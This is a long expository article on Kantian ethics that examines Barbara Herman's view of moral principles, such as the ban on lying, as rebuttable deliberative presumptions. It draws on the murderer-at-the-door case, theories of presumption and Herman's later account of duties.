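# Kantian moral principles as rebuttable presumptions in deliberation

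## What Kantian principles are and what it means for a principle to give way

Kantian moral principles are the rules of conduct, such as the bans on lying and on false promises, that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) and his followers derive from a single supreme principle of morality. Most readers take Kant to have held that the strictest of these rules have no exceptions. LibreTexts' *Kantian ethics*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual view that lying is wrong regardless of our feelings or the consequences. Some interpreters disagree. The American philosopher Barbara Herman reads the principles as presumptions, which settle what an agent must do unless the agent finds the right kind of justification for doing otherwise. The disagreement concerns both how to read Kant and what it could mean for a moral principle to give way.

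### The categorical imperative and the test of maxims

Kant called his supreme principle the categorical imperative. It is an imperative because it commands beings who could obey it but might not, and it is categorical because it binds them whatever they want. Most advice is not categorical. Someone who has decided to run a marathon ought to train, but only as long as she still plans to run it. Kant called commands of this sort hypothetical imperatives. A moral requirement still applies to someone who gives up a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy*, Kant's explanation is that moral requirements come from reason itself, so anyone who acts immorally also acts irrationally.

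The categorical imperative applies first to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. The encyclopedia gives its form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of action, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Two people can do the same thing on different maxims. For example, one shopkeeper may give correct change to keep her customers, and another because she thinks she owes it to them.

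Kant's first formula of the categorical imperative permits an agent to act only on a maxim that he or she can also will as a law for everyone. The universalization test turns this into a procedure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls:

1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances necessarily acts that way.
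3. Ask whether anyone could so much as conceive of acting on the maxim in a world with that law.
4. If so, ask whether a rational agent could will to act on it in that world.

Kant's own example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. His maxim is roughly "when I need money, I will promise falsely to repay a loan, in order to get it". If this maxim were a law of nature, everyone short of money would promise falsely, and everyone would know it, since that would be how nature works. Nobody would take a borrower's word, and no practice of giving one's word could get started. But the man's plan needs that practice, because it works only if the lender believes him. He has to imagine a world that both contains promises and contains none, so the maxim fails at step 3 and he must not act on it.

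The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes how trust would collapse if everyone made false promises. It objects that many people would then fail to get their false promises accepted, which contradicts the supposition that everyone adopts the principle of false promising. This objection does not depend on whether losing trust would be bad.

The test's result is also limited to one maxim, that of making a false promise to get money. A person who lies for another purpose, in other circumstances, acts on a different maxim. A general principle against lying therefore needs a further argument, and someone who thinks the principle has no exceptions has to defend that argument as well as the test.

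### Perfect and imperfect duties

A maxim that fails step 3 gives rise to a perfect duty, which requires or forbids definite actions. A maxim that passes step 3 but fails step 4 gives rise to an imperfect duty, which requires adopting an end but leaves latitude in how to pursue it. Kant's examples of imperfect duties are helping others and developing one's talents.

Kant considers a man who means to live for enjoyment and let his abilities go to waste. The man can conceive of a world where everybody does the same, but Kant held that he cannot rationally will it, because a rational being wills the development of all its abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reason unconvincing, since nobody has time to develop every ability, and rebuilds the argument from weaker premises. Everyone necessarily wills their own happiness, which requires some developed talents, both one's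 own and other people's. A pianist, for example, needs someone who can build pianos. A rational agent also wills the necessary means to his ends, so he cannot will a world in which nobody develops any talent.

The encyclopedia uses the philosopher Thomas Hill's formal distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty has the form "one must never (or always) do this in these circumstances", and an imperfect duty has the form "one must sometimes, and to some extent, do this". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that each person can observe a perfect duty towards everyone else. For example, a person can avoid cheating anyone but cannot help everyone.

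A principle does not give way when someone uses the latitude it allows. A woman who gives to one charity and walks past the next collector has not set aside her duty to help, because the duty never required that particular gift. The question is harder for perfect duties, which Kant wrote admit "of no exception in favor of inclination", meaning what the agent happens to want. His words clearly rule out exceptions that people make because it suits them, but it is much less clear whether they also rule out exceptions made for a moral reason.

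### The murderer at the door

One case has dominated the argument. A man fleeing from someone who means to kill him hides in a friend's house. The pursuer knocks and asks the friend where the man is hiding. The friend knows, and refusing to answer would give the man away, while a lie would probably send the pursuer somewhere else. The question is whether the friend may lie.

The case comes from a dispute in the 1790s between Kant and the writer Benjamin Constant. Kant's published reply is still the main evidence in debates over whether his principles have exceptions.

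### Four forms a principle can take

The principle against lying could have any of four forms, and the householder's position differs under each.

The principle could be exceptionless, settling what to do in every case it covers. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, an essay on the strategies people use to avoid case-by-case decisions, gives "Never lie or cheat" as an everyday example of a firm rule. For Sunstein, a rule fixes the result in individual cases fully, or nearly fully, in advance. If the principle takes this form, the householder only has to find out whether what he is about to say would be a lie. If it would, he may not say it. The danger to his friend gives him good reason to look for another way out, but it does not permit him to lie.

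Or the principle could list its exceptions and allow no others, such as "never lie, except to prevent a murder". The householder may then lie. This is far more lenient in his case, but the principle works in the same way as before, because somebody did the thinking beforehand and the householder checks the facts against a list. The list fails in cases that nobody foresaw. If the man at the door is a kidnapper, the principle forbids the lie because kidnapping is not on the list, although the reasons for lying are nearly the same. Adding kidnapping would fix that case but not other unforeseen ones.

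On a third view, the fact that an act would be a lie counts against it to some degree. The agent weighs this against the facts in the act's favor and does whatever has the most support overall. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, built a theory on considerations of this kind, which he called prima facie duties. The householder weighs the lie against his friend's life, and lies. Lying was among his options from the start, even though he had a reason against it.

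Finally, the principle could be a presumption, a rule that fixes what to do until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Sunstein mentions people who decide not to park illegally unless the circumstances really require it. A householder who reasons this way starts with lying ruled out. He then asks whether his friend's danger is sufficient reason to lie, and if it is, he may. Exceptions for murder or kidnapping don't have to be listed in advance. Herman's deliberative presumptions have this form, but only a justification of the right kind can rebut them, and the borrower's wish for money is not one.

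Weighing reasons and presuming against lying lead to the same decision when the householder knows that the man at the door is a murderer, which is why people confuse them. They can lead to different decisions when he is unsure. Suppose the man is angry and out of breath, and might be a murderer or an unpaid creditor. A householder who weighs will estimate the chances and lie if the reasons for lying are even slightly stronger. One who presumes against lying will lie only if his suspicion is a sufficient reason to do so.

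How much a presumption differs from ordinary weighing, or from an exceptionless principle, depends on how strong a reason must be to set it aside. If any slight advantage is enough, the presumption amounts to weighing with a rule for breaking ties, and if no reason could ever be enough, it is an exceptionless principle. Calling a moral principle a presumption therefore explains very little without some account of the standard for setting it aside.

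Sunstein gives practical reasons for choosing a presumption over a rule. People hope to make fewer mistakes than they would under a rigid rule, without making decisions too burdensome. A Kantian needs another basis, because whatever authority the principle against lying has, it does not come from making decisions easier.

### Presumption and the burden of proof

Theorists of argument usually begin their accounts of presumption with Richard Whately (1787–1863), an archbishop who wrote *The Elements of Rhetoric*. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton 2007) quotes his definition. A presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim already occupies the ground and "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it", not that it is probably true. The burden of proof therefore lies on whoever disputes the claim. Whately's examples include a possessor's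 right to his property and the standing of any existing institution.

Whately also thought that one presumption could rebut another. A reformer who wants to abolish a restriction faces a presumption against change. He can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so there is a presumption in favour of removing it. Its defenders must then show that it is needed.

He did not explain where presumptions get their force. He thought common sense would show anyone which side had the presumption. The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that this works only inside institutions. A court has the authority to make one party prove its case, but nobody has that authority in ordinary argument, so telling an opponent that the burden is on him amounts to asking a favour. The objection also applies to morality, which has no court either. A Kantian can at least point to the categorical imperative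 as the source. If maxims of deceit generally fail the universalization test, then a person who is thinking of lying has to justify it even before anyone looks at the details of the case.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a more exact account in 1983. *Legal argumentation, constitutional interpretation and presumption of constitutionality*, a paper on presumptions in law, quotes her general rule: given that *p* is the case, the person under the rule shall proceed as if *q* were true, unless or until that person has sufficient reason to believe that it is not. Ullmann-Margalit called the last part the "rebuttal clause". She wrote the rule as Pres(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is the fact that raises the presumption and *Q* the fact presumed. Godden and Walton lay out the inference:

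- Pres(*P*, *Q*)
- *P*
- Therefore, Pres *Q*

The conclusion is that *Q* is presumably so. That is weaker than *Q*, and someone can accept it while admitting that *Q* may be false.

In the presumption of innocence, for example, *P* is the fact that the state has charged someone with a crime, and *Q* is that person's innocence. Being charged is hardly evidence of innocence, but the court proceeds as if the accused were innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. Ullmann-Margalit writes that presumption rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". They help people who must act even though missing or conflicting information leaves a question open.

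The need to act does not settle what to presume, since a presumption of guilt would also allow trials to reach a verdict. Each presumption therefore needs its own justification, which Ullmann-Margalit allowed might be epistemic, moral or procedural. The justification for presuming innocence is mainly moral, because convicting an innocent person is a greater harm than acquitting a guilty one.

In *Putting the ‘presumption’ back in the ‘presumption of innocence’*, Yu (2022) argues that the presumption of innocence is a practical presumption, which requires people to proceed as if the accused were innocent, with a tentative commitment but no belief. Many criminal lawyers deny that it is a presumption, because they take presumptions to be inferences from one fact to another, as when a court takes someone missing for seven years to be dead. They ask how the police could believe in the innocence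 of a person they are investigating. Yu replies that they have confused presuming with believing. I think a presumption against lying is also practical. It doesn't rest on an estimate that lies usually turn out badly, so it would still apply to somebody who learned that most lies are harmless.

Ullmann-Margalit's rule does not fit morality perfectly. It presumes a fact, while a moral presumption prescribes an action: given that this would be a lie, do not say it, unless or until you have sufficient justification. The rebuttal clause also has to change, because on her account only new evidence about the presumed fact can rebut a presumption. The householder may already know where his friend is and what the murderer intends. He still has to decide whether saving a life justifies the lie, and no further facts about the murderer will settle that.

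The householder is also alone, but he can have a burden of proof without another party to argue with. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) distinguishes a burden to offer reasons to other people from a burden to have adequate support for one's own commitments. The householder has the second kind, so he needs a justification for lying even though nobody is asking him for it.

### Rebutting and undercutting

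To rebut a presumption is to give a reason good enough to set it aside in a particular case. According to Godden and Walton, how good the reason must be depends on what justifies the presumption, though the reason should not normally have to prove the opposite conclusively. They also point out that a successful rebuttal only removes the presumption. The claim then goes back to ordinary argument, where it may still be upheld. For the householder, a rebuttal makes lying an option but not a duty, and he still has to consider whether shouting for the neighbours would work as well.

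Undercutting a reason, by contrast, means showing that it does not support its usual conclusion in this case. In the standard example, from the philosopher John Pollock, an object looks red to you, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp is not evidence that the object is some other colour, but the object's looking red is no longer a reason to believe that it is red. If you instead heard from a reliable friend who saw the object in daylight that it is white, you would have a reason for the opposite conclusion, and you would have to decide which reason is better.

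Two people can agree that the householder may lie but disagree about why. One thinks the reason against lying is as strong as it would be with anyone else, but is outweighed by the life at stake. The other thinks the reason is undercut, meaning that it no longer applies, because the murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty to kill someone and has no standing to complain about being deceived.

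They will disagree about other cases. If the threat shrinks from death to a bruise, and then to a moment's embarrassment, at some point the first person must say that the lie has become wrong. The second need not, because her argument rests on the man's purpose, which can be bad even when the stakes are small. If the householder also has to mislead an innocent neighbour to keep the secret, the undercutting argument does not apply to that lie, because the neighbour is plotting nothing. That lie is permissible only if something outweighs the reason against it, and the householder may well owe the neighbour an explanation afterwards.

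## Herman's account: principles that set presumptions and judgments that rebut them

Herman developed the presumption reading in her 1993 essay collection, *The Practice of Moral Judgment*. In her view, whether a reason can set a presumption aside depends first on what kind of reason it is, and only then on its strength. A man who desperately needs money has no better justification for a lying promise than a man who would merely like some.

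She wrote the essays over several years. Her CV at UCLA (2016) dates the title essay to 1985 and "Murder and Mayhem", which is about violence, to 1989. The derivation of presumptions is in another essay, "Moral Deliberation and the Derivation of Duties". Put together, they give an account with four steps:

1. The agent notices which features of her situation need moral attention, using what Herman calls rules of moral salience.
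2. She applies the universalization test to a general type of maxim, such as deceiving people whenever it serves one's interest.
3. If that maxim fails, she has a presumption against acting in that way for that kind of reason, and she understands what is wrong with doing so.
4. She judges whether her own reason in this case rebuts the presumption.

### Rules of moral salience

The universalization test starts from a stated maxim, so the agent must first choose a description of what she is doing. Any action has many true descriptions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house occupied by Nazis. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing a water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Vaccarino Bremner (2022) explains in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* that everyone could act on a maxim of moving their arms, but a maxim of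 fatally poisoning the people in the house fails the test. Anscombe concluded that the test is useless because its result changes with the description.

Jonathan Dancy, who thinks morality does not depend on general principles, gives an example of how much an agent can miss. Causing someone pain is wrong unless the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence, and even then it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. An official who tests a maxim of punishing offenders will not learn from the test that he should have asked about the trial.

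Herman accepts that the categorical imperative is not enough by itself and that agents must also be able to discern "the moral marks of their actions and circumstances". They learn to do this through upbringing and moral training, so the rules of moral salience they acquire vary with culture and education. A child begins to learn these rules when she learns that grabbing a toy out of someone's hands is different from picking one up off the floor, although she could not state any principle about property.

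Herman says that these rules are "not themselves moral rules". A shopkeeper who has learned them will notice that a customer is relying on her answer and that she would need to think before giving a false one, but she will not yet know whether giving it would be wrong.

The universalization test cannot supply this knowledge, because an agent who applies it has already put into the maxim whatever she considers relevant. She could test a second maxim about which features to include, but she would have to decide what was relevant to that one too. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, describes a similar regress that Kant saw in judgment generally, where a rule for applying rules would need a further rule, and so on. A doctor may know what typhoid is and still fail to recognise a patient who has it. Kant concluded that people sharpen their judgment by practice and cannot acquire it by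 instruction.

This raises doubt about whether the knowledge consists of rules at all. The philosopher Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu gives a limited defence of the view that people can perceive an action's moral properties without essentially relying on rules. Herman could concede this without much damage to the later steps, which require an agent to recognise a deception and see that it matters. Someone who does that by trained perception alone can go on to the test.

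### Testing general maxims

Herman has an agent who sees that she is considering a deception test what Herman calls a generic maxim, which is more general than the exact maxim on which she would act. Kahn reconstructs the argument in *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*. A generic maxim has the form "to do x-type action for y-type reason". It represents a common pattern of justification and need not be any actual person's maxim.

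Her reason is a defect in the test. Interpreters disagree about what sort of contradiction a bad maxim produces. On the logical reading, nobody can coherently conceive of a world in which everyone acts on the maxim. On the practical reading, the world is conceivable but the agent's plan would not work in it. Herman finds problems with both readings but prefers the logical one. Its problem is that it "passes all restricted maxims when quite obviously they are not all permissible".

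The borrower from Kant's example could exploit this by stating his maxim as "when I need money on a Tuesday in March to replace a stolen green bicycle, I will promise falsely to repay a loan". If everyone acted on that maxim, a few lenders would lose money each year, but the practice of promising would survive. The maxim passes, although the day of the week and the colour of the bicycle are irrelevant to whether he may deceive the lender. Herman's solution is to test "to make a lying promise from self-interest", which leaves out such details. Details that do bear on the justification can come back in at step 4.

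Kahn objects that the test might go wrong with general maxims as well as overly specific ones, and that Herman gives no argument to the contrary. He adds that she never says how general a generic maxim has to be. She holds that deceitful promising fails the test but that paternalistic deceitful promising, which means deceiving someone for their own good, passes it. This seems to imply a presumption against deceitful promises but none against paternalistic ones, which Kahn finds hard to believe. He compares traffic law, where driving at 40 in a 25 zone is generally illegal, but driving an ambulance at 40 to an emergency is generally legal. Both statements are general, and Herman's definition gives no way to tell which of them sets the terms for deliberation.

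This criticism is hard to answer by making the maxims more general. A generic maxim includes a type of reason as well as a type of action, and "for the other person's good" is as general a type of reason as "for my own benefit". Herman needs another ground for requiring the paternalistic deceiver to justify himself.

### From a rejected maxim to a presumption

When a generic maxim fails, Herman takes the result as "setting a deliberative principle in the form of a presumption". An agent can rebut this presumption with "reasons (justifications) of a different sort". The maxim of self-interested deception fails, for example, so nobody may treat deceit as a routine means of getting what they want.

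There are two ways to understand the resulting principle. It could be a principle against deceiving people for self-interest. It would then be narrow and exceptionless, and no reason could rebut it, because it wouldn't apply to someone who deceives for another reason. Or it could be a real presumption against deceiving people, which applies to everyone who considers deceiving someone and which only some reasons can rebut. But the test rejected only deception for self-interest, so Herman has to explain why deception for other reasons is also suspect.

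Kant's low opinion of human honesty can partly explain the burden of proof. In *Middle Theory, Inner Freedom, and Moral Health*, Donald Wilson, who has written several papers on Herman's ethics, discusses Kant's worry that people let their desires dictate how they describe their own conduct. Wilson's example is a man who is kind to a rich relative because he hopes to inherit her estate, but who sincerely calls his kindness beneficence. If people often mistake self-interest for something better, someone who believes that she is deceiving for a good reason should still have to establish that she is. This justifies a burden of proof only as a precaution, since an agent who could be certain of her motives would not need it.

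A better explanation is that the same thing is wrong with deception whatever the deceiver's reason. Herman's account of this wrong comes from her essay on violence.

### Deception, coercion and violence

*Murder and Mayhem* (1989) begins with Herman's surprise at how little Kant's ethics contains about violent wrongdoing. Kant discusses lying, self-neglect and refusing to help people, but apart from suicide there is "a great silence about the darker actions". Herman thought violence a good test of the theory because everyone already knows that murder is wrong and why, so an interpretation that condemned it for an irrelevant reason would fail.

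Wilson, in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, explains why this is a problem for the practical reading of the test. On that reading, the false promiser takes unfair advantage of other people's honesty, since his lie works only because most of them keep their word. That is a plausible account of what is wrong with false promises, but it is absurd to think that killing someone is wrong because it is unfair to do so while everybody else refrains.

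Herman begins instead with what it takes to have a will. A rational agent can consider reasons as her own and decide on her own terms what to do. If people routinely deceived each other to get what they wanted, agents could not reliably act for their own reasons, because they would often act for reasons somebody else had planted. Herman concludes that universal deception is incompatible with the separateness of wills, so the maxim produces a contradiction in conception. The same goes for coercive violence. A robber who threatens a cashier until she opens the till is also trying to take over her choice, using fear instead of a false belief.

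Violence can also be used without coercion. Someone who knocks a man unconscious to get past him prevents him from doing what he wills but does not control his willing. Herman writes that "Coercion involves an attack on agency; violence, an attack on its conditions". She therefore holds that a maxim of non-coercive violence produces a contradiction in the will. Human beings cannot act effectively without functioning bodies, so no human agent can rationally will a world in which everyone is free to damage them.

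In all these cases the agent fails to "assign correct value to rational agency", which Herman regards as the content of moral wrongdoing. This also explains, as the test did not, why a person who deceives somebody for a good cause needs a justification even though the maxim that failed was a selfish one. She still takes over the other person's decision, and so does the paternalistic deceiver.

In *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, Wilson raises a difficulty for theories on which deception is wrong because it subverts or controls another person's agency, a description that fits Herman's. Suppose a woman asks the way to a job interview. A rival for the job might misdirect her on purpose, or a passer-by might misdirect her because he can't be bothered to think. She is equally lost in both cases, but only the rival tried to control what she did. Wilson grants that deliberate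 manipulation is worse, but he thinks the same concern for people's control over their own lives should condemn carelessness too.

Killing for convenience is a harder case. *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* (Kleingeld 2018) sets out Herman's analysis of the maxim to "kill whenever that is necessary to get what I want". A world where everyone acted on this maxim would be violent and underpopulated, but it is conceivable. Herman remarks that Hobbes, who imagined life without government as a war of all against all, "described it in some detail". The maxim fails only at the second stage, because anyone who wills anything must will the necessary conditions of her own continued agency, which include other people's treating her existence as a limit on what they may do.

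This reasoning makes the duty not to kill for convenience an imperfect duty, like the duty to help. The duty to help forbids a policy of never helping, but it allows someone to decline on some occasions. Herman asks whether someone who must not have a policy of killing may likewise kill sometimes.

Kleingeld answers no, arguing that the problem comes from confusing two ways of not helping. Kant permits a person who is committed to helping others to pass over a particular appeal, but acting on a maxim of not helping is always wrong. Acting on a maxim of convenience killing is likewise never permissible, even if the maxim produces only a contradiction in the will.

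A presumption against killing that convenience can never rebut would also make each killing for convenience wrong, and not just the policy. But this makes the duty to help stricter as well, since people could no longer refuse to help just because it would be a nuisance. According to Wilson's paper on violence, Herman does reject self-interested exceptions to this duty. She makes it more manageable by limiting it to other people's essential needs, the ones they must meet to go on acting as agents. Ordinary kindness then needs some other moral basis, and Wilson doubts that Herman has one to offer.

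Wilson also thinks that the classification hides what is worst about coercive violence. Borrowing money on a false promise and getting it at gunpoint are both attempts to control another person's choice, and for Herman they have the same basic fault, though most people think the gun makes a great difference. Wilson proposes to start instead from Kant's later argument that killing or maiming oneself is wrong because it destroys the bodily capacities that rational agency depends on. Applied to other people, this argument would put all serious violence under perfect duties. It would also avoid a problem in Herman's account, which leaves unclear which duties take priority when they compete.

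### What can rebut a presumption

Herman recognises only two sources of motivation, self-interest and morality. An agent's maxim can rebut a presumption, she writes, "only if its justificatory basis is something other than self-interest". This follows from the derivation, since there is a presumption against deceit because deceiving people for self-interest failed the test. A borrower who pleads his own need, however great, is offering the same reason that failed.

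Herman's account of desire, which Wilson discusses in *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009), supports the same view. Herman describes a deliberative field, an agent's overall conception of her good, within which her interests adapt to one another. She rejects the idea that deliberating means comparing the weights of separate interests. For example, a man who cares deeply about his marriage may also want a better job, but the job he wants is one that would leave him time at home. He does not have to turn down a job with constant travel reluctantly, because it does not attract him. In a moral person, Herman says, self-interest "does not carry a presumption of independent authority", because it has developed alongside her moral commitments.

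This is a believable picture of a good person's desires, but it does not show that a selfish man has no reason to lie. Herman still needs the argument from the failed maxim to answer him.

Kahn objects that Herman makes the permissibility of an action depend too much on the agent's motive. People who sincerely act for moral reasons can be mistaken about what morality requires, so it seems much too strong to hold that acting for a moral reason can always rebut a presumption. He compares her view to a suggestion by the Kant scholar H. J. Paton that "when I can cause anyone pleasure, I will do so" is a moral maxim if the agent adds "as long as the moral law allows it". That condition could be added to any maxim, including one of skinning people and eating them alive.

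Kahn is right that a moral motive cannot be enough to rebut a presumption. But in the sentence he quotes, Herman gives only a necessary condition for rebuttal. An agent who has some reason other than self-interest still has to judge whether that reason is good enough.

Herman changed her mind about how agents should judge exceptions. Kahn points out that in the title essay, general duties rest on the value of rational nature, and agents use the universalization test to decide about exceptions. In "Moral Deliberation and the Derivation of Duties", the test produces the general duties, and agents decide about exceptions by appeal to the value of rational nature. Kahn notes that Herman does not explain the change, but a good reason for it would be that the test is unreliable with specific maxims, and maxims for exceptional cases are usually specific.

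On the later version, an agent who wants to rebut the presumption against deceit has to connect her reason to the value of rational agency. Herman also limits which reasons can succeed. In a paper on violence, Wilson quotes her as holding that the value of "agential integrity", a person's standing as the one who decides what she does, "never permits exceptions (violation) for the sustenance of life" or for meeting people's true needs. As Wilson reads her, deception may still be justifiable in some circumstances.

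The limit is severe. Suppose a woman tricks a rich stranger out of the money for her friend's operation. Her motive is generous and a life depends on it, but Herman does not allow her to violate one person's agency to keep another person alive. The householder in Kant's example is in the same position if his only justification for lying is that it will save his friend's life.

A householder who lies to stop the murderer can also say that he is resisting an attack that is about to destroy another person's agency, whereas the woman's friend is only ill and the stranger is not attacking anyone. If this justification works, it is closer to undercutting the reason against lying than to outweighing it. A person who lies to save herself from a killer could say something similar. Wanting to live is self-interest, but her agency has the same value as anyone else's, and she could give the same justification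 if she were protecting a stranger.

It is less certain that Herman's theory can support that argument. In his paper on truthfulness, Wilson warns that theories of this type tend to become rigid. If people must respect each other's purposive agency whatever its ends, the duty protects murderers too. He proposes that people have no claim to help in harming others, because the point of respecting their freedom is to let them develop a capacity for rational self-control. Herman would need a similar restriction on the agency she wants to protect. She discusses conflicts between moral considerations further in "Obligation and Performance" (1990).

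### One deception and three callers

Suppose Ruth answers the phone at a small firm and a man asks for her colleague Ana, who is at her desk. Ruth could tell him that Ana left the firm last month.

Ruth has learned to notice when people are relying on her word. The caller cannot check what she tells him and will act on it, so she recognises the remark as a deception, not just a quick way to end the call. She considers the general maxim of deceiving people whenever it serves one's interest. If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody could reliably act for reasons of their own, so the maxim fails the test. Ruth therefore starts with the lie ruled out, knowing that she would be taking over a decision that belongs to the caller.

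Suppose Ruth wants to lie to one of Ana's customers so that he will buy from Ruth instead and she will earn the commission. Her reason is self-interest, which does not rebut the presumption against lying. She may not lie to him, even if the commission is large, she has debts, or he would pay the same price for the same goods.

Suppose instead that the caller is Ana's former husband, who used to beat her and is trying to find out where she works. Ruth still recognises the lie as a deception, and the presumption against it remains, but she should also notice the danger to Ana. Her reason for lying is no longer self-interest, and it may satisfy Herman's limit because the man is trying to regain control of Ana by force and wants Ruth's help. If it does, Ruth has rebutted the presumption.

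She still has to decide what to say. "We don't give out information about staff" would be true and might be enough, but it might also confirm his suspicion that Ana works there. Dunn criticises Herman and other Kantians for neglecting this part of deliberation and concentrating on whether a type of action, such as lying to protect someone, is permissible. Dunn thinks practical judgment consists mainly in picking out the particular action to perform.

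In a third, harder case, Ana's sister calls to say that their mother is in hospital. Ana is about to give an important presentation, and Ruth says that Ana is out because she wants to spare her the news until it is over. Ruth gains nothing by this, so her reason is not disqualified at the start. Herman's account of what is wrong with deception suggests that there is still a presumption against what Ruth did, although one could argue that there is none if paternalistic deception does pass the universalization test. Ruth misled the sister and decided for Ana whether she would hear the news in time to act on it. Ruth therefore needs a justification, and wanting to spare Ana's feelings is probably not enough.

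### Whether the test does any work

Ruth did a good deal of moral thinking before she tested anything, since she had to see her remark as a deception and the former husband as a threat. Vaccarino Bremner similarly observes that someone who judges that she is watching bullying, where others see only teasing, already has a good idea that she should step in. A critic can therefore argue that the salience rules contain all the moral content, and that the test merely confirms what a well-brought-up person already thinks.

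The objection is more serious when the upbringing is bad. Someone raised to think servants' feelings don't matter will leave those feelings out of her maxims, and she can test the maxims repeatedly without finding the mistake.

Herman insists that salience rules are not moral rules, which gives her part of a reply. The rules help Ruth notice that she would be deceiving a customer, but they do not settle whether a large commission could justify the deception. Many people who recognise a deception still think a small one is acceptable if the money is good. Herman's argument against them is that the general maxim fails the test, so the test adds something that the salience rules lack.

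This does not help with bad upbringing, where Herman needs a way to criticise the salience rules themselves. She looks for one in what Kant called the fact of reason, our consciousness that the moral law binds us. As Vaccarino Bremner presents the argument, this consciousness makes us aware of ourselves as moral agents, and so of the conditions on which human agency depends. Salience rules should pick out the features of a situation that bear on those conditions. Rules that leave out servants would then be mistaken, not just different from ours, because servants are agents too.

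Herman also calls for a "middle theory" between the theory of value and its application to cases. It would describe the particular ways human agents are vulnerable. A person could use it to check the rules she grew up with, for example by asking whether they taught her to notice when someone is too frightened to refuse.

Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Kant's text supports this use of the fact of reason. Kant introduces it as a premise in an argument that leads directly to the formula of universal law. The "moral law" in that passage may be the categorical imperative in its most basic form. If so, it cannot ground the salience rules independently of the test.

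Herman could stop appealing to the fact of reason and rely on the value of rational nature, which she uses elsewhere in the theory. But that makes a different objection more pressing. She would then be using the value of rational nature to correct the salience rules, explain what is wrong with deception and decide when a presumption gives way. Kahn asks why, if this value is a reliable standard for exceptions, Herman does not use it throughout. She could derive a presumption against deceit from it without testing any maxim, since deceit attacks rational agency and such attacks need justification. Herman herself derived general duties from that value in 1985.

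Herman's theory of value is therefore more likely than the salience rules to make the test redundant. She might not regard this as a great loss. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* she urges readers to stop thinking of Kantian ethics as a system of rules of duty, and she finds its central idea in practical rationality as a norm of unconditioned goodness. Her later work goes further in this direction, and in *Duty and Deontology* (2024) she describes duty as a "value-based deliberative principle".

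## Herman's later account of duties as sets of deliberative requirements

In her early work, Herman derived presumptions from maxims that fail the universalization test. In her later work, she starts from the value that a duty protects and treats the duty as a set of requirements on how people deliberate about that value. Some are strict, and others leave much to the agent's judgment. This change removes some difficulties in the early account but makes it less clear that a principle such as the one against lying is still a presumption.

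### From testing maxims to moral literacy

The change began with a broader idea of what moral agents learn. In *Moral Literacy*, a pair of lectures that she later included in a 2007 book of the same name, Herman (1997) describes moral literacy as a learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgment and action. Knowing facts isn't enough, just as being able to date the great nineteenth-century operas doesn't make someone musically literate if they can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi.

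Agents need this capacity because they encounter what Herman calls new moral facts, which their existing principles do not easily accommodate. One of her examples is the discovery that doctors were violating their patients' autonomy when they made decisions for them with little informed consent. An ordinary good upbringing had not prepared the doctors for that complaint.

Herman thinks people in this position can fall back on a more basic response. Most of us treat another person's pain as reason enough to stop what we are doing until we are surer of our judgment, and we can treat a complaint the same way. This is a presumption too, though a cruder one than those in her earlier essays, because the agent needs no maxim or test to apply it. It also helps with the problem of bad upbringing. If a servant dares to complain, the complaint can stop a man who learned as a child to ignore servants'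 feelings.

Martin's review, also titled *Moral Literacy*, describes the larger example that ends the 2007 book. Courts normally restore a victim's equal standing by punishing the wrongdoer. South Africa could not do this on the scale that apartheid called for, so its Truth and Reconciliation Commission acknowledged the victims' standing by creating a public history of what had happened to them. In Herman's view, this created new obligations for both victims and perpetrators. When people cannot follow the familiar requirement, they find another way to serve the value behind it.

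Herman gave up the universalization test gradually. Martin notes that in 2007 she still gave the formula of universal law priority over Kant's other formulas in deliberation. But she also gave a larger role to the two ends that Kant thought everyone must adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. In *Will, Obligatory Ends and the Completion of Practical Reason*, Reath (2011) explains that she did so because a requirement of universality can rule actions out but seems too thin to tell anyone what to pursue. In *Embracing Kant's Formalism* (2011), Herman answered Reath and other critics by arguing that Kant's formalism is compatible with close attention to everyday moral practice. Ten years later, in *The Moral Habitat*, she denied that there is a "categorical imperative procedure" at all, according to a review of the same title by Ameriks (2022).

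### Strict and open-ended parts of one duty

*Thinking About Imperfect Duties* (Herman, 2014), a draft from the project that became the book, shows what replaced the test. Herman argues that any account of a duty must say what the duty is for. Her general answer is that duties create a moral habitat, an environment in which free and equal people can live together and express their rational natures. She derives particular duties from what Kant called innate right, a person's basic claim to independence and equal standing. This includes a right to speak one's own mind, which supports a general presumption of truthfulness because people can reason together only if they say what they think.

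Herman says that if you borrow a book from a friend, you have a perfect duty to return it and an imperfect duty to look after it. The duty to return it means that wanting to keep the book is no reason to keep it. The duty to look after it means that you shouldn't leave it in the rain, but you don't have to devote yourself to its care. You have to judge how much trouble to take, and you should take more if your friend is fussy about her books.

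In *Duty and Deontology*, Herman uses "perfect" and "imperfect" to describe elements within a single duty, and she hopes eventually to abandon the division of duties into two types. A duty has a vertical structure, with strict requirements at the top and more open-ended ones below. What people learn in carrying out the lower requirements can change how they understand the higher ones. The duty must also cohere with the other duties in the system.

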